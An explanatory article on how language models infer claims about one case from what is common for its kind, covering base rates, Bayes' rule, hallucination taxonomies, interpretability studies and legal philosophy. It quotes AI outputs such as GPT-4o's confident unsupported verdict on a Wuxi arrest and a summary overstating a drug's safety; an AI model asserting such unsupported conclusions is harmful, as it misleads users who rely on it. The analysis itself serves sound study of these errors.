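# How language models draw false conclusions about one case from what is common for its kind

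## What does it mean to infer one case from what is common?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Many people now use these models to look things up and check claims. One error the models make is overgeneralised inference, which means asserting something about one case because it is common for cases of that kind. The error is easy to miss partly because the general fact is usually true.

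In an invented example, a user asks a model whether police in a certain town arrested a certain man for human trafficking last week. The model searches and finds nothing about the man, the town or the week. It answers that the police probably did arrest him, and it gives the true but general reasons that police often arrest people for trafficking and newspapers often report it.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a similar case in *CANDY*, a test of how well models check Chinese news claims. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the claim that police in Wuxi (the county in Chongqing, not the city in Jiangsu) had recently arrested human traffickers. GPT-4o judged that the claim was not a rumour and gave five reasons: Wuxi police had a history of solving trafficking cases; the security agencies treated trafficking as a priority; the Ministry of Public Security ran nationwide operations against it;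 media and police often reported such arrests; and trafficking was a global problem that China had taken effective measures against. The county police checked and found that no recent child-trafficking case had occurred there.

Guo and colleagues call the error "overgeneralized reasoning", meaning speculative reasons based on overly broad or superficial criteria. Their set-up made the error easier to make because GPT-4o had no search tool, was told to give five factual statements before its conclusion, and could choose only "rumor" or "non-rumor" as that conclusion.

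### Where the inference fails

Written out in steps, the invented case looks like this:

1. Police often arrest people for trafficking.
2. Something connects this man, this town and this week with one of those arrests.
3. So police probably arrested this man last week.

The first step is true, but nothing in the evidence supports the second. Step 1 supports the conclusion about the man exactly as well as it supports the same conclusion about his neighbour or anyone in the next town, and the conclusion can't be true of most of them. In the Chinese original of GPT-4o's answer, the fourth reason mentions frequent reports and then adds step 2 without evidence, saying that the Wuxi area is no exception.

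What carries a reader over the gap is plausibility, meaning how well a claim fits what is generally known, whether or not anything supports it in particular. What would close the gap is specific evidence, meaning information that bears on the case itself, such as a court record naming the man. (Had the model made up such a record, that would be fabrication, a different fault.)

People can separate what is true in general from what happened in one case when they have reason to. In July 2025, social media posts linked supposed child abductions around Garden City, Kansas, to trafficking. The city's police judged these claims separately from the general problem. In a notice carried by the Little Apple Post in *Police* (2025), they called trafficking "a serious concern that warrants vigilance" but said they had received no legitimate reports of such incidents locally and had made no arrests over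 the claims.

### The same arrests, counted three ways

A base rate is how often something occurs in a stated population over a stated period. When someone applies a base rate to one case, the population they pick is called the reference class. The claim "such arrests are common" is problematic largely because it leaves out both the population and the period.

Suppose a country has 1,000 towns of 20,000 people each, and its police make 1,000 trafficking arrests a year, spread evenly and independently over towns and weeks. That is about 19 arrests a week nationwide.

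| Question about a given week | Chance |
|---|---|
| Did police arrest anyone for trafficking, anywhere in the country? | Almost certain (the chance of none is about 4 in a billion) |
| Did they arrest anyone in this town? | About 1.9% |
| Did they arrest this resident? | About 1 in a million |

The town averages one arrest a year, or 1/52 of an arrest a week, so the chance of at least one in a given week is 1 − e^(−1/52), or about 1.9%. For the man in the question, the weekly chance is 1,000 arrests divided by 20 million people and by 52 weeks, or about one in a million. Those same 1,000 arrests would put trafficking arrests in the country's newspapers every week of the year, and a reader would be right to call them common.

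Real figures for the United States support the inference even less, if anything. *Human Trafficking Data Collection Activities, 2025* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2026) reports an estimated 2,950 trafficking incidents known to law enforcement in 2022. With a population of about 330 million, that is fewer than one incident per 100,000 people a year, compared with five arrests per 100,000 in the invented country. The comparison is rough because incidents are different from arrests and the estimate leaves out incidents the police never learned of. The report also counts 2,329 people referred to federal prosecutors in fiscal year 2023, under a broad definition that includes sexual exploitation of children. That is about 45 people a week, which is enough to keep the subject in the news.

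People also misread bare counts, a habit called denominator neglect. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of a British health service page whose only measure of benefit is that breast screening saves around 1,300 lives a year. No woman can use that figure to work out her own chance of benefiting. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes an experiment in which participants judged the effect of a drug. In one condition, 5 of 100 treated patients and 80 of 800 untreated patients died, so the drug halved the risk. But 5 looks tiny beside 80, and 71% of the participants who were poor with numbers overestimated the benefit, compared with 25% of those who were good with them.

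### What specific evidence adds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in odds, the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the local paper reports a trafficking arrest in the town, and such a report is 1,000 times more likely to appear if an arrest happened than if none did. The starting odds are 1.9 to 98.1, or about 0.019. Multiplying by 1,000 gives odds of about 19 to 1, or a probability of about 95%. Further reading about how common trafficking arrests are nationally could not have changed the figure for this town in that way.

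It is still only the town's figure. If the report names nobody, the man is one of 20,000 residents whom it might concern, and his chance is about 1 in 21,000. If it names him, his chance also rises to about 95%, provided that a false report would be as apt to name any other resident. (Real false reports are not so impartial. They tend to land on people whom somebody already suspects, and then the name is worth less.)

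The rule applies to an empty search too. Suppose the search would find a real arrest in the town nine times in ten. Finding nothing then lowers the chance that the town had an arrest from 1.9% to about 0.2%. So the model in the opening example answered "probably" even though its only evidence about the case was weak evidence against an arrest.

Using a base rate is not itself the mistake. In a famous problem, which *Why Does Rubin's Vase Differ Radically From Optical Illusions?* retells, a taxi is involved in a hit-and-run in a city where 15% of taxis are blue and the rest are green. A witness who is right 80% of the time says that the taxi was blue. Most people put the chance of a blue taxi at 80%, ignoring the base rate and relying only on the witness. Bayes' rule multiplies odds of 15 to 85 by a likelihood ratio of 4, which gives a 41% chance. The trafficking answer has no evidence like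 the witness's report, and it doesn't use the base rate either, which is far too low to justify "probably". Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether a very high base rate alone can justify a belief about one person, but that disagreement doesn't extend to a base rate of one in a million.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The probabilities come from training, which begins with pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes pretraining as learning the distribution of language in a large body of text. A model's stored knowledge, which is what it retains from training, includes particular facts, such as the capital of France, and a great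 deal about how stories of a certain kind usually go. An answer can draw on either, and a reader can't tell which from the finished sentence.

The other source is text supplied with the question. A user may paste in a document, or the system may search for documents and give them to the model, which is called retrieval. Retrieval often returns documents that are on the right subject but don't answer the question. The test is whether the text entails the answer, meaning that the answer must be true if the text is true. "Police in this town arrested two people for trafficking on Tuesday" entails that there was an arrest in the town, but no number of sentences like "Trafficking arrests rose nationally" would entail it.

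*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) gives a real example. The claim is that high school students arrested on campus are twice as likely not to graduate. The retrieved passage reports that high school dropouts are three and a half times more likely than graduates to be arrested. The passage doesn't entail the claim, because it gives the chance of arrest among dropouts, while the claim is about the chance of dropping out among arrested students. The model initially answered "support" all ten times, each with a probability above 98%.

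Claim checkers commonly choose among three verdicts: "supported" means that the material establishes the claim, "refuted" that it establishes the opposite, and "not enough evidence" that it does neither. The last verdict describes only the material, so it doesn't mean that the claim is false or has a 50% chance of being true. It is the right verdict for the man in the example, and would be even if he had been arrested and nobody had reported it. The Wuxi test that GPT-4o failed did not offer this verdict, but some others do. *RealFactBench* (2025), a set of about 6,000 claims, includes an "Unknown Rate" among its measures to show whether a model tends to be too cautious or too confident.

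Abstention means declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known. *I-CALM* (2026) cites a large body of work on questions where models should abstain because the question has no answer, lacks support or is underspecified. Models often guess instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares them to students who write something plausible on hard exam questions rather than admit they are unsure. But a model shouldn't always abstain, since one that replied "I don't know" to everything would be useless even though it made no errors.

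Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements are correct. If a calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty are right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a confident response need not be factually correct. A model can also be calibrated without distinguishing one case from another. In the invented country, about 19 of the 1,000 towns have an arrest each week. A model that gives every town a 1.9% chance each week is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't show which towns will have one. A model that answered "likely" for every town would wrongly predict an arrest in about 981 of them.

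### A probability, a hedged guess and a flat assertion

A model without specific evidence might reply to the user in any of these ways:

- "The chance of a trafficking arrest in a town of that size in a given week is about 2%."
- "It is likely that police arrested him."
- "Police arrested him last week."

The sentence with the 2% gives a probability and specifies that it covers towns of that size. The flat assertion is unsupported. The hedged guess causes the most confusion because it sounds modest, so a reader may mistake it for a cautious version of the 2%. *Analytic Standards* (2015), which sets the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's rules for intelligence reports, reserves "likely" for chances of 55 to 80%. A chance of 1.9% falls in the 1 to 5% band, for which the approved terms are "almost no chance" and "remote".

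Weakening a claim to "possible" does not help much, because people disagree about what the word means. *Def of Estimative Expressions*, a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, found satisfactory agreement on the meaning of "likely" and "probable", but not of "possible" or "might". Models inherit this ambiguity and add to it, because their estimates differ from people's. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn eleven such expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each, and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models averaged about 51 for "possible", and people about 37. The human average combines people who take the word to mean nearly zero with others who take it to mean nearly fifty. The models also put "likely" and "unlikely" somewhat higher than people do.

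The test used the words alone, with no event attached, so it can't establish that a model writing "likely" in a real answer has computed anything near the matching number. Earlier findings give some reason to doubt that it has. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and others in which models gave the same expression a higher number when they rated the attached statement as true. The same researchers saw a much smaller effect in people. *I-CALM* also cites comparisons of the probabilities models compute for their tokens with the confidence they state in words, which find both gaps and agreement.

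ODNI also requires its analysts to state their confidence in the basis for a judgment, which the word "likely" doesn't express. They must give this separately from the likelihood of the event, and the two may not appear in the same sentence. An answer on this pattern would put the chance of any trafficking arrest in the town last week at about 2% or lower. The next sentence would give the basis: the estimate rests on national figures, and the search found no report about the town or the man.

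## How does this differ from making things up?

Researchers call most false or unsupported statements by language models "hallucinations". The word covers several faults, including two that are easy to confuse with overgeneralised inference. Fabrication is inventing a detail that has no basis, such as a source, quotation, person or number. Misremembering is attaching a real fact to the wrong person, place or date. Any of the three can produce the sentence "police arrested him last week", so the sentence alone doesn't show which fault caused it.

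### Three tests for one answer

These questions usually separate the faults:

1. Does the answer rely on a general premise, and is the premise true?
2. Did the model invent a new detail?
3. What ground would an honest account of the answer give?

Suppose the user from the opening example asks again whether police arrested the man for trafficking. They didn't, but the model gives one of these replies.

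| Reply | True general premise? | Invented detail? | Honest ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes. Prosecutors charged him in case 4471." (No such case exists.) | None | Yes, the case | None |
| "Yes. Police arrested him at the bus station." (They arrested another man of that name there.) | None | No | A report about somebody else |
| "Yes. Police often make arrests for trafficking." | Yes | No | How common such arrests are |

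Each fault calls for a different check. Anyone who looks up case 4471 will find that it doesn't exist. A search does turn up the bus-station arrest, so the checker has to notice that the man's age or address is wrong. Looking up the facts won't reveal the fault in the reply about frequency, because the only reason it gives is true. Likewise, a fact-checker who went through the five reasons in GPT-4o's answer about the Wuxi arrests would have found little to correct.

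In the reply about frequency, the arrest itself came from the user's question, and the model only agreed to it. If the user had asked what the man did last week and the model had volunteered an arrest, that would be an invention too, even if the model had started from the same true premise.

The question about grounds asks what could justify the reply. What the model actually computed is a separate matter, and the text may not reveal it. (GPT-4o gave five reasons about Wuxi because its instructions asked for five, so they may have had little to do with its verdict.)

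### True and still unsupported

Suppose police did arrest the man but nobody reported it. The reply based on frequency would then be true, and an accuracy score would count it as correct, but it would be no better supported than before.

Accuracy scores can hide how often a model judges a case by what is common for its kind. On a test of 100 ordinary-sounding claims about arrests, 70 of them true, a model with no information about the individual cases scores 70% if it accepts every claim because such arrests are common. A model that has learned the facts of 40 cases and guesses at random on the other 60 also scores about 70%.

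Researchers disagree about whether a true but unsupported answer is a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, which excludes correct answers. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, accept that hallucinated content can be true, because they compare an output with the model's training data and the supplied text rather than with the world. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) includes statements that a human expert judges to be unverified, which would cover the lucky answer about the arrest. But its definition applies only to statements without qualifying language, so the same answer would no longer count if the model added "probably", even with no more evidence.

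The disagreement affects published numbers. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences, and only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

Kim and colleagues also propose a test for wrong answers, which is to ask the question again with different wording, instructions or settings, but without adding hints. If any version gets the correct answer, they conclude that the model could access the knowledge and call the error a semantic illusion. If every version gets a confident wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation. This makes sense for questions with many possible answers, but it would work badly on a yes-or-no claim like the one about Wuxi.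 If a model knew nothing about the case and guessed at random, ten rewordings would produce at least one correct answer 1,023 times in 1,024, and its error would be mistaken for misapplied knowledge. If a model knew just as little but consistently answered "yes", its error would be called a confabulation.

### Factuality, faithfulness and the labels in between

Most taxonomies start from two standards. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes factuality as absolute correctness and faithfulness as adherence to the input. For example, a summary is unfaithful if it says that the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine when the article says that the regulator approved it.

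Overgeneralised inference can fail on either factuality or faithfulness. The Wuxi answer failed on factuality, and it had no source text to be faithful to. If a model reads an article about national arrest figures and concludes that police arrested a particular man, that conclusion is unfaithful to the article even if it is factually correct.

More specific labels for factual errors don't fit much better. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) divides these errors into contradictions of known facts and "factual fabrication", which includes any claim that available sources can't verify. A guess about an unreported arrest would therefore count as fabrication, even though the model made nothing up.

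In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish eleven types of hallucination. The invented court case would be a "fabricated entity". The namesake's arrest would be a "factual inference error", a type that includes confusing one individual with another. The verdict based on frequency probably belongs under "fictional attribution", which covers claims about real people or things that reliable sources can neither confirm nor disprove. That label would apply only until somebody checked the claim. Once the Wuxi police had checked, GPT-4o's answer contradicted a known fact, although the answer and its grounds had not changed.

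Xu and colleagues also trained models to detect these types. Their main model correctly judged whether a text contained a hallucination 89% of the time. It did far worse at recognising factual inference errors, with an F1 score of about 27 out of 100 (both misses and false alarms lower F1), and often labelled them "no hallucination". The researchers attributed this mainly to missing background knowledge. GPT-4o had been instructed to create the errors by altering correct texts, so the scores may not apply to errors that models make without being asked to.

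When a model works from supplied documents, its errors are usually divided into those that contradict the text and those that add to it. *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of labelled answers, calls these "conflict" and "baseless" information and divides each into evident and subtle cases. An invented court case and a false conclusion drawn from what is common are both baseless. The subtle category might include the false conclusion, but it also includes other implicit errors.

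*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a stricter relabelling of the same collection, which marks 3,540 more passages as hallucinated, including some in 676 answers where the original annotators had marked nothing. The new label "inference stated as fact" covers 621 of these passages (17.5%) and is the closest match to overgeneralised inference in any of these schemes. It is still broader, since a model can state an inference as fact without relying on what is common.

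*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) grades claims in notes about conversations between doctors and patients, to separate good inferences from bad ones. If a patient reports burning stomach pain and takes antacids, a note of a likely peptic ulcer counts as a supported inference. Information with no inferential basis at all counts as "speculated overreach". Suppose a note attributes high blood pressure to a patient because many people his age have it. That claim has some inferential basis, but nothing the patient said bears on it, so it fits neither grade. The paper's example of overreach doesn't settle how to grade such a claim, because the example looks more like a contradiction. In it, the patient reports no family history and the note records a family history of diabetes.

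*HACK* (2025) lists what earlier taxonomies sort by: the kind of fact, the context given, how outdated the information is, and the task. It also mentions a 2021 scheme that separates false answers from answers that don't match the model's own "beliefs". The ground for the claim sets overgeneralised inference apart, but none of these schemes sorts by it.

### From one study to everyone

The largest group in the relabelled collection, with 1,367 passages (38.6%), is "unsupported generalization". The name suggests overgeneralised inference, but the group also includes the reverse error, in which an answer ends with a claim about what is common instead of starting from one. For example, one answer goes further than the retrieved text by calling a country a "common route" to another for people joining an organisation.

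Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured the reverse error. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of them of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Coders marked a conclusion as generalised if it did any of the following:

- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective";
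- reported a result in the present tense rather than the past;
- recommended an action.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had such a conclusion. The table gives the number of summaries, out of 100, that had one. The "accuracy" prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
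| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more common in every model that got both prompts, except Claude. Across the whole study, it multiplied the odds of such a conclusion by 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it, but they didn't test this. Asking the models to work step by step made no significant difference. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76%.

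This study's headline figures are easy to misread. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that chatbots were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify. That figure comes from an odds ratio of 4.85, in a comparison with expert summaries of the same 100 articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, and odds ratios exaggerate differences when the outcome is common. For example, LLaMA 3.3's odds ratio against the original abstracts was about 39, but 89 of its summaries generalised compared with 20 of the abstracts, which is about four and a half times as many. The paper also reports that Claude models didn't differ significantly from the abstracts while ChatGPT-4.5 did. That contrast means little for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was one summary apart from ChatGPT-4.5, but the older Claude 2 did match the abstracts closely.

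Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether the summaries were faithful, not whether the broader claims were justified, and some of the changes they counted look harmless. In one summary, the finding that coffee "did not" significantly increase a kind of irregular heartbeat became "does not". Other changes matter more. A trial found that two particular weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug an "effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

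Later work suggests that models may simply rate broad claims as more convincing. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated scientific conclusions and generic claims higher than laypeople or experts did. ChatGPT-5 preferred generic claims for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly disliked them.

One error can also follow the other. A parent who reads that dulaglutide is effective and safe for young people with diabetes may conclude that it will be safe for her son. Her conclusion is an overgeneralised inference, and in this case the general premise also goes beyond the evidence.

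### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) looks inside the model to tell recalled facts from guesses. For example, a model completes the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored Lindgren's birthplace, or it may have assumed that a person with a Swedish-sounding name comes from Sweden, which would be an overgeneralisation that happens to be correct.

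Their method, PRISM, builds a separate set of examples for each model and sorts them into four scenarios:

- **Generic language modelling:** the text continues without stating a fact, as when "Benjamin later joined a number of" leads to "other".
- **Guesswork:** the model gives the right type of answer but is unsure of it. GPT-2 XL completed "Joseph Clay was originally from" with "Ohio", though the right answer was Philadelphia.
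- **Heuristics recall:** the model is consistent but relies on a surface cue. It made Hirashima Hideyoshi, whom the researchers had invented, a citizen of Japan.
- **Exact fact recall:** the model has stored the fact and retrieves it.

The first criterion for sorting examples is whether the model is completing a fact at all, which requires an answer of a valid type, such as a place name for a birthplace. The second is confidence, and an answer counts as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the prompt, and as guesswork if it appears for only one.

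The last criterion is whether the answer depends on a heuristic. Saynova and colleagues used three filters to test this. First, they checked whether the subject and the answer share words, as when a model says that Olre Hellspirit comes from "Hell". Second, they asked the model where the person's name is common and checked whether it gave the same place. Third, they replaced the name with "he" or "she". If the answer doesn't change, the wording of the prompt may be enough to produce it. To estimate whether a model had memorised a fact, the researchers used the subject's Wikipedia page views, with a cut-off of 1,000. Their examples of heuristics recall all use invented subjects, about whom a model can't have memorised anything.

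They then applied the filters to CounterFact, a dataset that earlier researchers had used to find where models store facts. GPT-2 XL had answered all 1,209 of the items correctly, but it probably relied on heuristics for 510 of them: the wording of the prompt for 335, the person's name for 155 and both for 20. They also counted 365 items about subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised, and 172 of these were among the 510. That left about 478 items, or 40% of the correct answers, as likely cases of exact recall.

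Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing to see whether the scenarios differ inside the model. This method scrambles the subject's name inside the model, which makes the original answer less likely, then restores the model's internal values one place at a time to find where the answer's probability recovers. For exact recall in GPT-2 XL, the probability recovered mainly in the middle layers at the last token of the name, where earlier research had located stored facts. For guesswork and generic text, the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most, while for heuristics recall no location was decisive.

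When the researchers mixed roughly equal numbers of recalled, heuristic and guessed answers, the average tracing result looked like exact recall, although two-thirds of the answers were heuristic or guessed. So averaging over correct answers can make a model seem to recall facts more often than it does. A small classifier using the tracing results identified the correct scenario out of four 72 to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

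A second experiment blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt. The answer's probability fell by about 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesswork, but hardly at all for heuristics. The result for heuristics makes sense when the cue is the wording of the prompt, but it is odd when the cue is the name itself, and the researchers say this needs deeper analysis.

There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. The filters show only that a heuristic could have produced an answer, and they miss some cases. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident answers about invented subjects in which no filter found a cue. The tracing results also changed when the model gave its answer a low probability. The models were GPT-2 XL and two versions of Llama 2, all far behind current systems, and the task was to complete short English sentences that begin with the subject.

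Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They blocked information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, and "unassociated" otherwise. Saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears near his name, would be an associated error, while saying that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, when the model has stored nothing about her, would be an unassociated one.

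Of 12,293 answers by LLaMA-3-8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors. Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct recall. Detectors that read LLaMA's internal values scored 0.91 to 0.93 at separating unassociated errors from correct answers, but only 0.58 to 0.69 for associated errors, where 0.5 is chance. Training the model to refuse also worked less well for associated errors. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors, but also 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to them.

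The Obama error is a case of misremembering, and the Johnston error may be a guess at something typical. A guess from a Swedish-sounding name is harder to classify, because it uses the name but nothing the model has stored about the person. The results suggest that a detector could flag many guesses about obscure people if someone can inspect the model. Cheang and colleagues note that access restrictions prevent such inspection of commercial models.

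### An invented birth date

The three tests don't give a clear answer for birth dates. Kalai and colleagues use the prompt "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday?" and ask the model to give a day and month only if it knows them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) calls a fact like this "arbitrary", meaning that a model can't work it out from the rest of its training data. If the model doesn't know the date but gives one anyway, it has fabricated a detail.

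An invented detail may still be based on what is typical. Suppose a user asks when a certain scientist was born, and the model knows only that she finished her doctorate in 2001. Most people finish a doctorate at around 30. If the model uses that pattern to answer "She was probably born around 1970", it is openly giving an estimate. If it answers "She was born around 1970", it states the estimate as a fact about her, which is overgeneralised inference. If it answers "She was born on 14 March 1971", it is fabricating, though it may have taken the year from the same pattern.

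Some evidence suggests that models fill gaps this way. *NameBERT* (2026) looked at 1,041 factual questions whose answers were people's names. GPT-4o got 33.6% right, but its wrong names had roughly the same mix of national and ethnic origins as the right ones. We would expect this if the model based its inventions on what is typical, although the overall mix doesn't show whether each wrong name suited its question. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well 38 models recalled scholarly references. Recall improved with model size and with how well the training data covered the topic. Where both were low, the models produced "templated fabrication", which suggests that they kept the usual form of a reference and made up the details.

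When a fact is missing, a model's tendency to fall back on what is typical can lead it both to draw false conclusions from what is common and to make things up. The two errors differ in what the model claims and what it bases the claim on, so a single sentence can contain both. If a model replies "Police arrested him on Tuesday, as they often do in such cases", it has inferred the arrest from how common arrests are and made up the day.

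## When does a base rate justify a conclusion about one case?

If 80 of the last 100 building projects in a city finished late, and nothing else is known about the next one, the best estimate is that it has about an 80% chance of finishing late. Forecasters commonly start with a figure like this and then adjust it for the details of the case. Bayes' rule works in the same order, multiplying the starting odds by a likelihood ratio. So ignoring base rates is a mistake too, and a common one.

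### Leaving out the rate

In 1973 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to read short descriptions of individuals from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. They told some participants that the group had 70 engineers and others that it had 30. Each participant then estimated the chance that the person described was an engineer. A description of a man who enjoys mathematical puzzles should multiply the odds by the same factor for everyone, so the odds should have been about 5.4 times as high, (70/30) ÷ (30/70), among participants who had heard that there were 70 engineers. But both sets of participants gave nearly the same answers. People who got no description used the proportions correctly, while those who read a description with no useful information typically answered 50%, whichever proportion they had heard.

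Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. *CogBias* (2026), a study of such biases in language models, summarises Kahneman and Tversky's explanation that people judge by how well a description matches their idea of the type. People make the same mistake with medical tests. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and gives a false alarm to 10% of healthy women, in a population where 1% have the disease. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, along with 99 of the 990 who don't have it. So only 8 of the 107 women with a positive result, or about 7%, have cancer. Physicians estimating this chance sometimes give the 80% detection rate instead. Research cited in *CogBias* found that people make the mistake less often when they see counts, as here, rather than percentages.

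### One person, many rates

Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a certain driver is to have an accident this year. He is 62 and owns a sports car. In these invented records he belongs to every group:

| Group | Drivers | Had an accident last year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5% |
| Aged 60 to 65 | 80,000 | 2,400 | 3% |
| Sports car owners | 20,000 | 1,800 | 9% |
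| Sports car owners aged 60 to 65 | 40 | 3 | 7.5% |

These rates are all correct, but they range from 3% to 9%. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The bottom row is the narrowest class here, but 40 drivers are too few for a reliable rate. Three accidents among them could easily come from a true rate as low as 2% or as high as 20%. Narrowing the class further makes the estimate even less reliable. The narrowest possible class contains only this driver in this year. Its rate is either zero or 100%, and the insurer is trying to find out which.

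This problem has affected criminal sentencing. In 1991 officers at New York's Kennedy airport caught Charles Shonubi with about 427 grams of heroin in balloons he had swallowed. The trial court found that he had made seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total weight. Nobody knew how much he had carried on the earlier trips, so the judge estimated it from the amounts officers had seized from other Nigerian heroin swallowers at the same airport. An appeals court required specific evidence about Shonubi's own trips, so in 1997 it rejected the estimate. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, which made toll collectors another possible reference class, though nobody suggested using them.

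Evidence that seems specific to one case can also depend on a reference class. Lewis Ross, a philosopher who works on legal proof, notes that one could estimate the chance that an eyewitness is mistaken by comparing her with other witnesses. She belongs to many classes of witness, including people who witnessed something at night and people who know the defendant.

### Three cases against relying on probability alone

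Many philosophers and lawyers deny that a high base rate can justify outright belief or a verdict, even when everyone agrees on the class. The problem for belief appears in a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, under a rule that a person may believe anything with a probability of at least 99%.

1. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so the rule lets her believe of each one that it will lose.
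2. If she may believe each of several claims, she may believe all of them together.
3. So she may believe that every ticket will lose.
4. But she knows that one ticket will win.

A stricter threshold doesn't help, because a larger lottery produces the same contradiction. We have to reject either the rule or step 2. Henry Kyburg, the philosopher who devised the puzzle, rejected step 2. He had good reason to, because small risks of error add up, so a thousand beliefs that are each 99.9% probable can easily include a false one.

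Most people would say that a woman with one of a million lottery tickets doesn't know before the draw that she will lose. They would say she does know she has lost once she reads the winning number in a newspaper, even if newspapers misprint more than one number in a million. Giving up step 2 doesn't explain this difference.

In the gatecrasher case, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced in 1977, a rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and they sue one spectator for the price of admission. In a civil case the claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more likely than not. The chance that this spectator didn't pay is 50.1%, so on probability alone he should lose. But the same figure applies to every other spectator, so the organisers could sue all 1,000 and win each time, although 499 of the defendants had paid.

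The Blue Bus case compares a rate with a witness. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, begin with a bus that causes harm. In one version, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time identifies it as a Blue Bus Company bus. In the other, nobody saw whose bus it was, but the company runs about 70% of the buses in the area. Courts readily accept the witness and are usually reluctant to rely on the company's share. The argument runs as follows:

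1. If probability alone justified a verdict, equally probable claims would justify the same verdict.
2. The witness and the company's share make Blue Bus's responsibility equally probable.
3. Only the witness justifies a verdict against the company.
4. So probability alone doesn't justify a verdict.

Step 2 needs the condition that half of the area's buses are blue, because a witness who is right 70% of the time makes the claim 70% probable only in that case. If 30% are blue, the odds are 30/70 × 70/30 = 1, so the probability is 50%. Adding the condition repairs the argument. Step 3 is more open to dispute, because it relies on what courts do and what most people think is fair.

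Courts haven't been entirely consistent either. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson discusses *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a Massachusetts case of 1945. Mrs Smith lost, even though she showed that a negligently driven bus had harmed her on Main Street and that the defendant had the only franchise to run a bus line there. But in 1980 a Michigan court held the rental company Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks.

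### What a rate might lack

Thomson argues that a base rate lacks a causal connection to the individual case. In her example, a cab causes an accident, and the only relevant evidence is that Red Cab operates 60% of the town's cabs. If a witness sees a red cab hit somebody, the cab's colour helps to cause her report. But if Red Cab was responsible for the accident, that did nothing to cause its share of the town's cabs. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, this matters on Thomson's view because a correct verdict shouldn't be just luck, and if a verdict based only on Red Cab's share were correct, it would be by luck.

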